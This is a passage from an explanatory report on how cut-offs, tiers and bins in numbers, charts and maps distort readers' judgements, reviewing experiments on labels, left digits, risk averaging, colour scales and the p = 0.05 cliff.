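| Lottery with the larger prize | 71.7% | 41.2% | 30.5 |
| Phone with the longer battery life | 71.1% | 35.6% | 35.5 |
| Air conditioner using less electricity | 65.2% | 2.2% | 63.0 |
| Same air conditioner, "random" cut-offs | 59.1% | 11.8% | 47.3 |

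The lotteries paid winners real money. One offered a 16% chance of 50 cents, worth 8 cents on average, and the other a 26% chance of 25 cents, worth 6.5 cents. When the cut-offs put only the second lottery's chance of winning in the "high" category, 59% of people chose it despite its lower average value. A cautious person might reasonably prefer the better chance of winning, but the position of the cut-offs is no reason to prefer it. The average values differed by only 1.5 cents, though, so people had little reason to think hard about the choice.

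In another experiment with a real reward, 201 people said how much they would pay for each of two torches. One lasted 12 hours and weighed 17 ounces, and the other lasted 9 hours and weighed 5 ounces. When the cut-offs separated the torches only on battery life, people offered an average of $4.97 more for the longer-lasting one. When the cut-offs separated them only on weight, people offered an average of $1.55 less for it, but this difference was not statistically significant. Wang gave one randomly chosen participant the torch they had valued more, which rewarded people for knowing which torch they preferred but not for naming accurate amounts.

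These choices are only indirect evidence of accentuation, because people can choose differently without seeing the distances differently. The phone experiment measured perceived distance directly. One phone had 18 hours of battery life and 64 GB of storage, and the other had 10 hours and 128 GB. After choosing, the 201 participants rated each difference from 1 (slight) to 7 (significant).

| Difference rated | Cut-off between the phones | Both phones in one category |
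| --- | --- | --- |
| Battery life, 18 hours and 10 hours | 5.72 | 5.68 |
| Storage, 128 GB and 64 GB | 6.31 | 5.28 |

Wang combined the ratings into a single measure of how much larger the battery difference seemed than the storage difference. A mediation analysis, which tests whether an effect passes through an intermediate step, linked the cut-offs to people's choices through this measure. In the separate ratings, though, the cut-off changed the perceived storage difference by about a point and barely changed the perceived battery difference. People rated the differences after choosing a phone, so some may have given ratings that justified their choice. The experiment supports accentuation for storage, but it doesn't show that every cut-off has this effect.

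Wang also ran an experiment with five cupcakes that had between 110 and 190 calories. The 300 participants learned that one bakery put red signs on cupcakes with at least 140 calories, while another used 160 as its cut-off. They then saw the menu of one bakery. On a 7-point scale, participants rated their likelihood of buying the 150-calorie cupcake at 4.95 on average when its sign was green and 4.24 when it was red. The difference between the two menus came mainly from this cupcake, the only one whose sign changed. Since participants knew that the bakeries used different cut-offs, they had good reason not to take the sign too seriously.

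### Competing explanations

One possible explanation is that categories change perception itself. *Face based categorization, context based categorization and distortions in the recollection* summarises classic work in which people found it easier to distinguish two hues from different colour categories than two hues equally far apart within the same category. This could matter for colour bands on maps, but it explains Wang's results poorly, because readers can tell "500" from "400" equally easily wherever the cut-off lies.

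Memory offers a better-developed explanation. The psychologists Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea proposed in 2000 that people combine an imprecise memory of an item with what they know about its category. Their category-adjustment model treats an estimate as a weighted average:

estimate = *w* × remembered value + (1 − *w*) × category mean

If memory errors are random, the weight that gives the smallest average squared error is:

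*w* = variance within the category ÷ (variance within the category + variance of memory errors)

People give more weight to a memory when it is precise or when the category is wide. Duffy and colleagues (2006) explain that moving estimates towards the category's centre biases them but makes them more accurate on average, because it reduces random error.

Suppose a reader remembers each of the four risk scores from the earlier example with a typical error of 5 points, but remembers its tier perfectly. If scores are spread evenly within tiers, the best estimate gives a weight of 0.57 to the remembered score and the rest to the tier's centre, which is 10 for "low" and 30 for "medium". The average estimate is then about 15 for a score of 19 and about 25 for a score of 21. The gap between these two scores grows from 2 points to almost 10, while the gap between 21 and 39 shrinks from 18 points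 to about 10.

Across all scores in a tier, this method cuts the typical error from 5 points to 3.8. It even helps slightly with a single score of 21. But it raises the typical error in judging the gap between 19 and 21 from 7.1 points to 8.7, because the two estimates move in opposite directions. So a reader can use tiers sensibly to remember individual scores and still do worse at comparing scores on either side of a cut-off.

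People can also use the boundaries of a category to adjust an uncertain memory. If "medium" starts at 20, a reader who vaguely remembers a score as 17 but knows that it was "medium" can rule out anything below 20. *Estimating stimuli from contrasting categories* (2007) presents a formal model in which people improve their average accuracy by ruling out answers that fall outside the category, and tests it in four experiments on the sizes of squares. Ruling out these answers also pushes estimates apart across a cut-off, without any pull towards the centre of the category.

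Krueger and Clement's second experiment is a problem for the simplest version of the memory account. If people pull every estimate towards the middle of its month, they should do so even when they judge only one month. The students who judged one month did this for May, but not for March or April. Krueger and Clement prefer an account in which people average the specific days they remember, giving more weight to similar ones. In this account, people pay more attention to the month's name when several months are involved, so 30 May reminds them of other days in May more than of equally close days in June.

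The evidence for the category-adjustment model is also disputed. In *On the Category Adjustment Model*, Duffy and Smith (2018) re-examine the work by Huttenlocher, Hedges and Vevea. They reanalysed data from a later experiment on line lengths and found that people's estimates were biased towards lines they had just seen. In several analyses, the estimates had no significant relation to the average of all the lines so far. A pull towards recent items can look like a pull towards the centre, but it doesn't require people to have learned anything about the category as a whole.

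The model does not easily explain a category effect when the number is printed on the page, because the memory error is then zero, *w* is 1 and the category should have no effect. The model could still apply if people are uncertain about what the number means. *Categorical perception as inference under uncertainty* describes how the model can explain effects on perception as well as memory, and the experiment with inches and centimetres fits this idea. But when Wang surveyed separate groups of people about the attributes in the experiments, they said they were familiar with the attributes and confident in judging them.

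People may assume that whoever drew the cut-off had a reason. Wang tested this with 402 people choosing between two air conditioners. Half of them picked letters that supposedly stood for different possible cut-offs, though Wang had fixed the cut-offs in advance. Making the cut-offs seem random reduced the swing from 63 points to 47, so people's trust in them may account for about a quarter of the effect. It could account for more if some participants assumed that all the possible cut-offs were sensible.

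Foroni and Rothbart's results also count against this explanation. Labels that supposedly came from doctors had no more effect than labels from other students. Some students made up their own labels, and these also influenced their judgements. The students could have thought the divisions meaningful because the researchers had chosen them, but tick marks in the same places had no effect without labels.

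The remaining explanation is that comparing categories takes less effort than weighing 100 square feet against 2 miles. Wang suggests that people use categories as a shortcut without checking whether they are useful. If so, larger rewards should weaken the effect. The effect still appeared in the lottery and torch experiments, but the stakes were too low to rule the explanation out. In the phone, air conditioner and torch experiments, participants had to type in the correct cut-offs before they could continue. Ordinary readers rarely study cut-offs so closely, so these experiments may exaggerate the effect, but the studio, yoghurt and lottery experiments didn't have this step and produced swings of 30 points or more.

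### When it makes sense to use the category

Using a score's tier is rational for someone who remembers the score only roughly. But when the score is on the page, "21 (medium)" contains no more information about the system than "21" does, because a reporter works out the tier from the score. The reader can only learn something about the scale from the tier. For example, they might learn that experts consider 21 worrying, or that a developer has to add safeguards once a system reaches 20. Either would be a good reason to treat 19 and 21 differently.

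The "random" air conditioner cut-offs gave people no such reason, at least if they believed the story about the letters. Because Wang assigned people to the two sets of cut-offs at random, a swing of 47 points implies that at least about half of them would have chosen differently with the other set. The noise levels and electricity use were the same for everyone. Some people may have been nearly indifferent between the two models and lost little by choosing based on the labels. But Wang had instructed them to aim for as little noise and electricity use as possible, and the cut-offs affected neither.

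Wang expects the effect to be weaker when people have a reason to compare items within a category, such as a display that also ranks them. A report could give readers that reason by listing the systems in each tier in order of score, which would draw attention to the difference between 21 and 39. None of the seven experiments tested such a ranking.

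## Experiments on cut-offs that readers supply themselves

The yoghurt experiment by Wang included a group who saw the numbers without colours. This group may not be a neutral comparison, because readers may divide a scale on their own, even without a printed line or label, and so not take in every difference at its true size. Wang studied cut-offs that came from outside, whereas other researchers have looked for the ones that readers bring with them.

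### Left digits and round numbers

In a common test of number sense, people see a line that runs from 0 to 100 and mark where a given number belongs. Adults are very accurate at this, but they place 39 and 41 further apart than they should. Psychologists call this the left-digit effect, because the two numbers begin with different digits. Patalano and colleagues (2023) collected estimates for every number on the line from 60 adults and compared several models of the errors. One of the models gives the units digit too little weight. In simplified form:

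perceived value = 10 × tens digit + *w* × units digit

If *w* is 0.9 (an illustrative value), 39 becomes 38.1 and 41 becomes 40.9, so a gap of 2 looks like 2.8. The gap between 41 and 49 shrinks from 8 to 7.2. A reader like this slightly underestimates differences within each group of ten and makes up for it with a jump at the next ten. The students who estimated temperatures made a similar error at the ends of months.

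Which digit affects people's judgments depends on the scale. On a line from 0 to 1,000, people exaggerate the distance between numbers with different hundreds digits, such as 598 and 601. Kayton and colleagues (2022) contrast these with pairs like 348 and 352, where the tens digit changes but the hundreds digit does not.

The effect also appears in large purchases. *Leftmost-digit-bias in an enumerated public sector?* cites research in which used cars with 79,900 to 79,999 miles sold for around $210 more than those with 80,000 to 80,100.

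*The Top-Ten Effect* (Isaac and Schindler, 2014) reports six studies indicating that people divide long ranked lists at round numbers, into a top 10 or a top 25, and exaggerate the difference between neighbours on either side of the line. They therefore see a bigger improvement in a move from 11th to 10th place than in a move from 10th to 9th. If the left-digit effect applied to rankings, the move from 10th to 9th should seem more impressive, because it takes an item into single digits.

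Isaac and Schindler also used data from the Graduate Management Admission Council, which runs the main entrance exam for business schools. Isaac explains in Poets&Quants' *The Psychology of Business School Rankings* (2023) that potential applicants' interest in a school rose more when it moved from 26th to 24th in the *U.S. News & World Report* ranking than when it moved from 24th to 21st. All of these ranks begin with a 2, so the left digit can't explain the difference. But applicants may not have supplied the top-25 cut-off themselves, because schools advertise that they are in the top 25 and some applicants may only look at a list of 25 schools.

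The experiments don't have this problem, and one of them suggests that people can change their cut-offs quickly. According to a Fast Company article quoted in Rather Inventive's *Why We Love Top 10 Lists*, participants who had seen a list of unusual length, such as a "Top 19", perceived a smaller gap between 10th and 11th place.

Ranks alone can't show whether these judgements are accurate, because the 10th and 11th schools could be nearly identical or far apart in quality. But readers have no reason to expect that quality usually drops most sharply just after 10th place.

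### Probabilities in numbers and pie charts

Psychologists have known for decades that people respond unevenly to changes in probability. A rise from 0% to 1% feels larger than a rise from 30% to 31%, and so does a rise from 99% to 100%. The usual explanation is that people treat "not happening", "a chance" and "happening" as different categories. Schley, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *How Categorization Shapes the Probability Weighting Function*, argue that people also see boundaries within the "a chance" category.

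The newest version of this preprint tests the idea in four studies. In the first, people named the smallest sure payment they would accept in place of a gamble, and their answers rose more when the chance of winning crossed into a new left digit. In the second, left digits shifted people's choices between gambles with real incentives. The third used pie charts, and people's sensitivity jumped at halves and quarters instead. The fourth reanalyzed data George Wu and Richard Gonzalez published in 1996. A standard model with a smooth response to probability made errors in the same direction wherever a pair of gambles crossed a boundary. This is useful evidence because Wu and Gonzalez did not design their experiment to look for left-digit effects.

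The 2020 version describes in detail a sure-payment experiment in which 1,008 participants considered four hypothetical gambles with a $200 prize. Each increase of 4 percentage points in the chance of winning raised the gamble's expected value by $8.

| Change in the chance of winning | Increase in the gamble's average value | Increase in the payment people wanted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 44% to 48% | $8 | $4.19 |
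| 48% to 52% | $8 | $7.55 |
| 52% to 56% | $8 | $3.81 |

People reacted almost twice as strongly to the step across 50% as to other steps. They priced that step most accurately, and it stands out because they reacted too little to the steps on either side. The experiment can't show that the left digit caused the stronger reaction, since 50% is also the point at which winning becomes more likely than losing.

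A second experiment in the 2020 version covers the rest of the scale. Schley and colleagues gave 100 people in Britain a series of choices and paid them according to one of their answers. One option might be a 33% chance of winning £1, and the other a 28% chance of winning £1 plus a 1% chance of winning £5. The two are worth the same on average, so a person who finds the step from 28% to 33% unusually large will tend to take the first. In other choices, the 5-point step left the first digit unchanged, as with 14% and 19%. A change in the first digit raised the odds of choosing the safer option by about 27%, which would increase its share of choices from 40% to 46%, for example. The analysis separated this effect from the particular influence of 0% and 100%.

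Schley and colleagues think the boundaries depend on context, and tested this with gambles whose chances of winning the main prize differed by 14 percentage points. When the chances were 18% and 32%, 69.7% of people chose the safer gamble, compared with 55.1% when they were 20% and 34%. They take this as a sign that people form different categories for different sets of numbers. A simpler possibility is that people subtract the first digits, which differ by two between 18 and 32 but by only one between 20 and 34.

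The pie-chart result means that the same two probabilities can seem close in one format and far apart in another. When printed as numbers, 39% and 41% fall on opposite sides of a boundary, while 24% and 26% do not. The reverse is true in a pie chart, which has a boundary at the quarter.

In *Probability Distortions Reflect Boundary Repulsions*, Bedi (2025) added a boundary at 50% in one experiment and boundaries at 34% and 66% in two others. People gave lower values just below a boundary and higher values just above it, and the boundary at 50% shifted their valuations of lotteries by about 15%. The experiments were small, with 59 to 71 people each, but they suggest that the familiar distortions near 0% and 100% can occur at any point that people treat as a boundary.

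### Sorting evidence into two piles

Fisher and Keil (2018), in *The Binary Bias*, argue that people summarise many values, such as a page of customer ratings or the results of several studies, by sorting them into two piles and comparing the piles. Their six studies had a total of 1,851 participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information*, people divide the values at the midpoint of the scale, which they infer if it isn't marked, and tend to ignore how far each value is from it.

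Suppose two products each have 30 ratings from one to five stars.

| | 1 star | 2 stars | 3 stars | 4 stars | 5 stars | Mean | Ratings above 3 minus ratings below 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 3.0 | +10 |
| Product B | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 3.0 | −10 |

Products A and B have the same mean rating and the same standard deviation. A reader who sorts the ratings into good and bad counts 20 good and 10 bad for A, and the reverse for B, so A seems much better. This reader overlooks that A's bad ratings were the lowest possible and B's good ratings were the highest.

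Someone who mainly wants to avoid disappointment could reasonably choose A, since two-thirds of its buyers liked it, but would be wrong to think A has the higher average. Fisher and Keil found this bias in people's explicit statistical estimates and in their health, financial and policy decisions. They report that other statistical features of the data could not explain it.

When people combined conflicting scientific reports, they also paid attention to whether each report was favourable and gave the wrong weight to how strong its result was. If three studies find a benefit of 1 point and a fourth finds a harm of 6 points, the average effect is harmful, but a reader who only counts the studies on each side sees three in favour and one against.

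Readers who count the scores on each side of the midpoint can reverse the ranking that the means would give. Suppose evaluators test two AI systems on three hazards, again on a scale from 0 to 100 where higher is worse. The first scores 51, 51 and 0, and the second scores 49, 49 and 100. The first looks riskier because it has two scores above the midpoint and the second has only one, but the first's mean is 34 and the second's is 66. These scores are extreme, but readers can make this error even when a report prints no tiers.

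The bias appeared in sequences of information and in many kinds of graph. In a summary reproduced by TherapyToronto, Fisher and Keil suggest that it may be a shortcut for processing large amounts of information. If so, it would be most likely in long reports, where readers have the most numbers to combine.

### Averaging risks instead of adding them

Medicines usually have more than one side effect, and each extra one makes it more likely that a patient will have at least one. Mourali and Yang (2023) ran eight studies with 5,152 participants for *Misperception of Multiple Risks in Medical Decision-Making* and found that people can judge the total risk to be lower when a small risk is added to a large one.

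The conference slides *Subtractive Risk Judgments in Health and Medical Care Decisions* describe one of the experiments. Some participants read about a medicine with a 30% chance of causing abdominal cramps, and others read about one that also had a 1% chance of causing blurry vision. The second medicine's chance of causing at least one side effect is 30.7% if the two are independent, and it can't be below 30% however they are related. Yet people rated the medicine with two side effects as less risky, and the published studies also found that people were more willing to take the riskier medicine.

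Mourali and Yang explain this in two steps. First, people turn the numbers into categories. They draw on fuzzy-trace theory, which Reyna (2008), in *A Theory of Medical Decision Making and Health*, applies to medical choices. According to this theory, people rely more on the gist of a number, such as "high risk", than on the exact figure. Second, people average the categories:

overall impression = *v* × impression of the first risk + (1 − *v*) × impression of the second risk

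Here *v* is the weight given to the first risk. Suppose a reader sees a 30% risk as "high", which feels like 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, and a 1% risk as "low", which feels like 10. With a *v* of 0.9, the overall impression is 64, 6 points lower than for the first risk alone. Adding instead of averaging would have raised it above 70. The small risk probably gets little weight, because equal weights would cut the impression to 40, and the University of Calgary's *Haskayne researcher finds better ways to communicate a medication's risks* (2022) describes the real reduction as slight. People who were good with numbers made the same error as everyone else.

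A lower rating alone doesn't prove that people used categories, because averaging the exact percentages, 30% and 1%, with the same weights also gives a lower figure, 27.1%. Better evidence comes from Mourali and Yang's report that the effect disappeared when the task required people to use the exact probabilities. This fits the idea that the effect depends on gist, although a task that demands exact figures may also encourage people to add them.

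The effect also disappeared when one side effect was very likely. The slides describe a test of this with 1,551 people, in which the first side effect had a probability of either 45% or 75%. Mourali and Yang had predicted that people would stop averaging once one risk seemed too high, perhaps because a single unacceptable risk is enough to decide their judgment.

Graphs were a more practical remedy. The effect disappeared when a graph emphasised that the risks add up, for example by stacking a bar for the small risk on top of a bar for the large one.

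Stating the total probability may not be enough. Karmarkar (2022) reports thirteen experiments on outcomes that can come about in several ways. When people learned the probability of each pathway, which is lower than the total, they judged the outcome less likely, even though they had also been told the total. Judgments of severity seem to follow a similar pattern. Boston University's *Danger! Danger!* describes research by Daniella Kupor in which people found a drug that could cause seizures less threatening when it could also cause congestion and fatigue.

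A longer list of hazards may not always make a product look safer, because other theories predict the opposite. *One Too Many?*, a paper on lists of risk factors, explains that extra detail can make an event easier to imagine and so seem more likely, and that people often take more risk factors to mean greater risk. These findings may be compatible with those on side effects, because a risk factor is a reason to expect one particular event, while a side effect can be listed with its own small probability, such as 1%.

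### What a comparison with plain numbers measures

If people who see only numbers also use cut-offs, an experiment that compares them with people who see tiers measures the difference between two ways of binning, which can understate the total error among people who see tiers. In the example used earlier, the tiers begin at 20 and 40, where the left digit also changes. Suppose people who read plain numbers see 19 and 21 as 3 points apart, and people who also read "low" and "medium" see them as 5 points apart. The experimenter will correctly conclude that the tiers added 2 points, but may also assume that the first group judged the gap accurately. That group overestimated the gap by 1 point, so the second group's total error is 3 points.

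With a cut-off at 25, both 19 and 21 would be "low". The shared label could then offset some of the left-digit effect, and the experimenter might find that tiers improved judgements of the gap between the two numbers. A reporter could learn little from either result about tiers with other cut-offs.

Researchers can avoid the problem by comparing both groups' judgements with the true distances or, as Wang did, by moving the cut-offs while everyone reads the same numbers. Both groups should then apply the same cut-offs of their own, so a difference between them must come from the printed ones. The comparison with Wang's group without colours is harder to interpret. A cut-off that separated the yoghurts on fat moved choices by 28 percentage points relative to that group, while one that separated them on sugar moved choices by 17. People without colours may already have seen a line between 8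 g and 10 g of sugar, where the number of digits changes, or they may have cared more about sugar. The same caution applies to graphs and maps, since viewers can see bands in a smooth range of colours.

Even if people bin numbers themselves, binning by reporters can distort readers' judgments more. Readers who see the number can look at it again, and the distortions from left digits seem fairly mild. With the illustrative weight of 0.9, a reader of plain numbers sees 19 and 21 as 2.8 points apart, whereas a reader shown only the tiers can see a gap of 20. A printed cut-off could still be an improvement if it marks a level that matters, because a change of left digit has no such meaning.

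## Experiments with maps and charts

Chart and map designers have long disagreed about binning. One side argues from the expressiveness principle mentioned earlier that a continuous quantity, such as elevation, needs a visual property that also varies continuously, such as a shade of grey. The other side can point to contour maps and weather maps, which have used bands for generations.

### The dispute over unclassed maps

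A choropleth map colours each district or country according to a statistic, such as population density. Most use only a few colours, each standing for a range of values that cartographers call a class. The first choropleth map, which Baron Charles Dupin made in 1826, had no classes. Classes became normal within a decade, apparently for technical rather than theoretical reasons, according to the blog post *classed cartograms* (2009).

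In 1973, the geographer Waldo Tobler used a line plotter to fill each area of a map with crossed lines so that its darkness matched its value. This removed the technical reason for grouping values into classes, but a psychological reason remained. *Statistical accuracy and map enhancement in choroplethic mapping*, a conference paper on the dispute over classes, explains that readers can distinguish only a limited number of shades. Critics feared that the extra detail would stop readers from seeing the overall pattern. One critic, Michael Dobson, also expected readers to take longer and work harder.

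In experiments, Jean-Claude Muller asked readers to pick out the areas of high, medium and low density on an unclassed map, which is shaded continuously. Their choices closely matched the three classes that a statistical procedure produced, and Muller saw this as a reason to doubt that maps needed classes. The result also shows that readers can easily bin a smooth map themselves, so leaving out the classes may not stop them from thinking in tiers.

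Mapmakers who use classes have to choose the cut-offs. Kelly, in *Review of Unclassed Choropleth Mapping*, warns that three common methods produce very different and possibly misleading maps. Suppose six districts have values of 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 and 30, and the map has three colours. Classes of equal width would give the first five districts the same colour, while classes with equal numbers of districts would spread those five across all three colours.

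| Method | Lightest colour | Middle colour | Darkest colour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equal intervals | 1, 2, 3, 8, 9 | none | 30 |
| Equal-sized groups (quantiles) | 1, 2 | 3, 8 | 9, 30 |
| Natural breaks | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9 | 30 |

Equal-sized groups give 9 and 30 the same colour but give 2 and 3 different ones. Natural breaks keep the values in each class as close together as possible, which works well here. But the cut-offs depend on the data, so a colour may stand for different values on next year's map. *Exploropleth* (2025), which presents a tool for comparing such methods, warns that a careless choice can create false patterns.

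### Peaks, averages and slopes on one map

Padilla and colleagues studied maps of terrain, where elevation varies continuously, rather than the maps of districts that the dispute was about. They recruited 499 people in the United States through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and split them into five groups of about 100. One group used the continuous grey map, and the other four each used a map with a different band width. The elevations ran from 75 to 510 metres, so even the coarsest map, with 40-metre bands, had about eleven shades, far more than the three or five common on choropleth maps. Participants did the twelve tasks in random order.

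| Task | Effect of binning on accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Click on the highest point | 40 m bands better than continuous |
| Click on the highest point in a box | 20 m bands better than 30 m bands |
| Click on a point at 275 m | 40 m bands better than 30 m bands |
| Choose the box with the higher peak | None detected; 73% correct overall |
| Rank three boxes by their peaks | None detected; poor results overall |
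| Click on the steepest point | Unclear; most people clicked in the wrong area |
| Give the elevations beside that point | Bands better than continuous |
| Choose the box with the steeper point | None detected; 62% wrong overall |
| Rank three boxes by their steepest points | None detected |
| Estimate a box's average elevation | None detected; large errors overall |
| Choose the box with the higher average | 40 m bands worse than all other versions |
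| Click on the steepest point at 355 m | Unclear; many people clicked far too low |

Binning helped people read values. Their estimates of the lowest elevation next to the point they had clicked were off by an average of 135 metres with continuous shading and 86 metres with 40-metre bands. Matching a shade to one of eleven greys in a legend is probably easier than finding it on a smooth scale. But 86 metres is still a fifth of the map's elevation range.

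People also found the highest point more accurately with 40-metre bands than with continuous shading. Their average errors were 3.25 and 4.93 on a lightness scale from 0 to 100, or about 14 and 21 metres. Padilla and colleagues suggest that the highest band may have stood out from its surroundings.

The coarsest bands made it harder to compare average elevations. Only 63% of people with 40-metre bands chose the box with the higher average elevation, compared with 86% of people with continuous shading. Two areas can differ in elevation and still be mostly the same shade, just as scores of 21 and 39 can both be "medium". This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that continuous shading never had a clear advantage in accuracy, although the claim holds for narrower bands, where 79% to 87% of answers were correct.

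The experiment provides little evidence about whether bands help people judge steepness. Asked to find the steepest point on the map, most people clicked near a peak, although the steepest point was beside a hollow. Most also chose the wrong box when comparing steepness, perhaps because they expected high ground to be steep. If most people misunderstood the task, changing the shading was unlikely to help them much. The two boxes were also similar, with maximum gradients of 44.3 and 41.7 on the researchers' measure.

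People were often faster with continuous shading, although Dobson had expected it to slow them down. Completion times differed between versions in eight tasks, and in each of these people were faster with continuous shading than with at least some of the banded versions. For example, finding the highest point in a box took people 12.0 seconds with continuous shading and 16.9 seconds with 40-metre bands. In most of these tasks, people with 20-metre bands were about as fast as those with continuous shading, so the delay seems to come from coarse bands, not bands in general. Padilla and colleagues suggest that people may have looked less carefully at the continuous version.

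Confidence differed between versions in four tasks, without a consistent pattern. People who compared two peaks using 40-metre bands rated their confidence at 3.98 out of 7, compared with 4.99 for those using continuous shading, but the two groups' accuracy did not differ detectably.

Some of the accuracy results may be due to chance. The researchers corrected for comparing five groups within a task, but not for testing accuracy in so many tasks. With eleven tests, a strict correction would require a p-value below about 0.0045. The results for reading the lowest elevation and comparing averages would meet that threshold, but the result for finding the highest point (p = 0.033) would not. It is also odd that participants did worse with 30-metre bands than with narrower bands in one task, and worse than with wider bands in another. This could be due to chance or to where the edges of the bands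 happened to fall on this terrain. The experiment used only one map, so it can't separate the effect of the bands' width from that of their position.

### Colour bands that nobody drew

The greys in that experiment differed only in lightness. Many scientific maps instead use a rainbow scale, in which blue changes gradually into green, yellow and red. Viewers tend to see this continuous scale as separate bands of colour, which can suggest boundaries that aren't in the data. This is partly why many experts advise against rainbow scales.

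In *Examining Implicit Discretization in Spectral Schemes*, Quinan, Padilla and colleagues (2019) studied the bands that people see in three common rainbow scales. Different people divided the scales in consistent ways, so a rainbow map can give its readers similar tiers even though nobody chose the cut-offs or printed them in the legend. The bands also varied with the dataset, so a mapmaker can't fully predict them from the colour scale alone.

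Other colour scales also have bands. Reda, in *Rainbow Colormaps*, estimates their number from the names people give to colours. The method samples 100 evenly spaced colours from a scale and keeps merging neighbours with similar names until no similar groups remain. A common rainbow scale has six groups and a scale of blues has two. Viridis, a popular scale designed to look smooth, has four.

Reda and Papka (2019), in *Evaluating Gradient Perception in Color-Coded Scalar Fields*, tested whether such bands help people judge steepness. They showed 105 people pairs of computer-generated terrains and asked which was steeper on average. This was a better test than asking people to find a single steepest point, because the terrains in each pair were nearly identical in other respects and people practised with feedback first. The difference in steepness shrank by one step after each correct answer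 and grew by three steps after each mistake. It therefore settled at the level where people were right about 75% of the time, because at that rate three correct answers offset each mistake.

The table shows this difference for three continuous colour scales. Steepness is the average change from one pixel to the next, as a percentage of the whole scale.

| Colour scale | Visible bands | Difference needed for 75% correct |
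| --- | --- | --- |
| Cool-warm (blue, grey, red) | moderate | 2.86 points |
| Rainbow | strong | 3.05 points |
| Viridis | weak | 3.61 points |

People needed a difference in steepness about 26% larger to notice it with viridis than with the cool-warm scale. The effect was small to moderate relative to the variation between people. Reda and Papka think viewers judge steepness from the patches of colour, which are smaller and more numerous where the terrain is steep, much as the lines on a contour map are closer together there.

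Some results fit this explanation less well. Reda and Papka had predicted that the bands would help less on busier maps, where the patches are smaller, but the bands helped about as much on those maps. The rainbow scale has stronger bands than the cool-warm scale but did no better. The three scales also differ in how their lightness changes, and Reda and Papka acknowledge that they haven't ruled out other explanations.

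Even if bands help people compare terrains, they may not help someone follow a few scores over time. Each terrain had 40,000 pixels and many places where one colour met another, so a single misleading boundary had little effect on the overall impression. In the earlier example of quarterly scores of 19, 21, 39 and 41, the only steps that crossed a cut-off were the two small ones. The terrain maps also kept every value, as a report does when it prints "21 (medium)" and not just "medium".

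Reda's later experiments found a drawback to colour bands. Participants looked for the odd one out among several maps. One map differed from the rest in its overall structure and another in a small local pattern. Strongly banded scales made participants more likely to notice the overall difference, while less colourful scales made them more likely to notice the local one. In a third experiment, participants could switch between two colour scales. They tended to choose the more useful scale for the data and benefited substantially from having both, despite having little experience with such maps.

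### Wide bins and false jumps

Charts can also use bins to summarise many data points. Suppose a university gives a scholarship to every student who scores at least 70 on a test, and an economist wants to know whether it raises later earnings. The economist can look for a jump in earnings at 70, a method called regression discontinuity. Plotting thousands of students individually would make the graph unreadable, so economists usually divide the scores into bins and plot the average earnings in each. Readers then have to judge whether the averages jump at 70 or continue smoothly.

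Korting, Lieberman and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Inference and Graphical Representation in Regression Discontinuity Designs*, tested how bin width affects this judgement. They created artificial data resembling the data in 11 published economics papers, which let them control whether there was a jump and how big it was. Participants, mostly educated people without specialist training, each watched a tutorial and classified 11 graphs, two of which had no jump. The researchers set the bin widths with two standard formulas, one producing a few wide bins and the other many narrow ones.

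The table shows results from a round with 340 people that also tested fitted lines, which are smooth curves drawn through the data on each side of the cut-off. The last column is for a jump of about a third of the standard deviation of the individual data points around the curve.

| Design | Saw a jump that wasn't there | Missed a modest jump |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow bins | 7.3% | 60.9% |
| Narrow bins with fitted lines | 5.4% | 55.5% |
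| Wide bins | 21.8% | 37.9% |
| Wide bins with fitted lines | 30.4% | 36.7% |

Without fitted lines, people were three times as likely to see a false jump with wide bins as with narrow ones. The difference was even greater in two earlier rounds, where false alarms rose from about 5% with narrow bins to 26% and 31% with wide ones. Fitted lines had a less consistent effect. With narrow bins, they raised false alarms from 3.6% to 17.9% in one round but made little difference in the round shown above. A vertical line at the cut-off had almost no effect, and neither did the unlabeled tick marks that Foroni and Rothbart added to their scale of drawings.

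Wide bins may mislead people because they hide noise. With many dots, a reader can see how much they vary and compare this with the step at the cut-off. A few averages look smoother, so a small chance difference at the cut-off may seem meaningful. Korting and colleagues did not establish the cause, and an earlier eye-tracking study found no gaze pattern that predicted success.

Wide bins also helped people detect real jumps, especially modest ones. For jumps of 0.9 standard deviations, people in the first round were right at least 90% of the time with either width. The better design therefore depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If false alarms and missed modest jumps are equally bad, the study found no significant difference between wide and narrow bins in the total harm from mistakes. If a false alarm is four times as bad as a miss, narrow bins are better. Korting and colleagues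 recommend narrow bins without fitted lines as a starting point.

Expertise did little to reduce false alarms. Among 95 researchers who saw graphs with narrow bins, the false-alarm rate was about 8%, slightly higher than for non-experts who saw the same graphs. Another 48 researchers saw wide bins and had a much higher rate. Most of the researchers expected wide bins to perform worst even when the jump was large, but wide bins led to the fewest missed jumps.

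The researchers were better at noticing a jump than at estimating its size. Their error rates for noticing jumps were close to those of one of the best statistical tests. But a simple statistical method estimated the size of the jump with a smaller typical error than theirs for all 11 types of data.

### The cliff at p = 0.05

A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there is no effect. It can take any value between 0 and 1, but researchers conventionally call a result "statistically significant" if its p-value is below 0.05. In 1963, Robert Rosenthal and John Gaito reported that psychology researchers' confidence in a result dropped suddenly as the p-value rose above 0.05, a pattern that became known as the cliff effect.

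Helske, Helske and colleagues (2020), in *Can visualization alleviate dichotomous thinking?*, tested whether a different display could reduce the drop. They asked 113 researchers from various fields to imagine a trial of a medicine and rate their confidence that the medicine increased body weight, on a slider from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The researchers saw results with eight p-values, from 0.001 to 0.8, in each of four formats.

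All four formats included a 95% confidence interval, a range around the estimated effect that excludes zero when the p-value is below 0.05. The first format gave the interval and the exact p-value as text. The second drew the interval as a plain bar with a line across each end. In the third, the bar's colour faded beyond the ends of the interval. The fourth, a "violin" plot, also faded but was widest around the estimate and narrowed towards the tips.

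| Format | Average drop in confidence from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 |
| --- | --- |
| Text with exact p-value | 0.19 |
| Plain bar | 0.23 |
| Fading bar | 0.10 |
| Violin | 0.13 |

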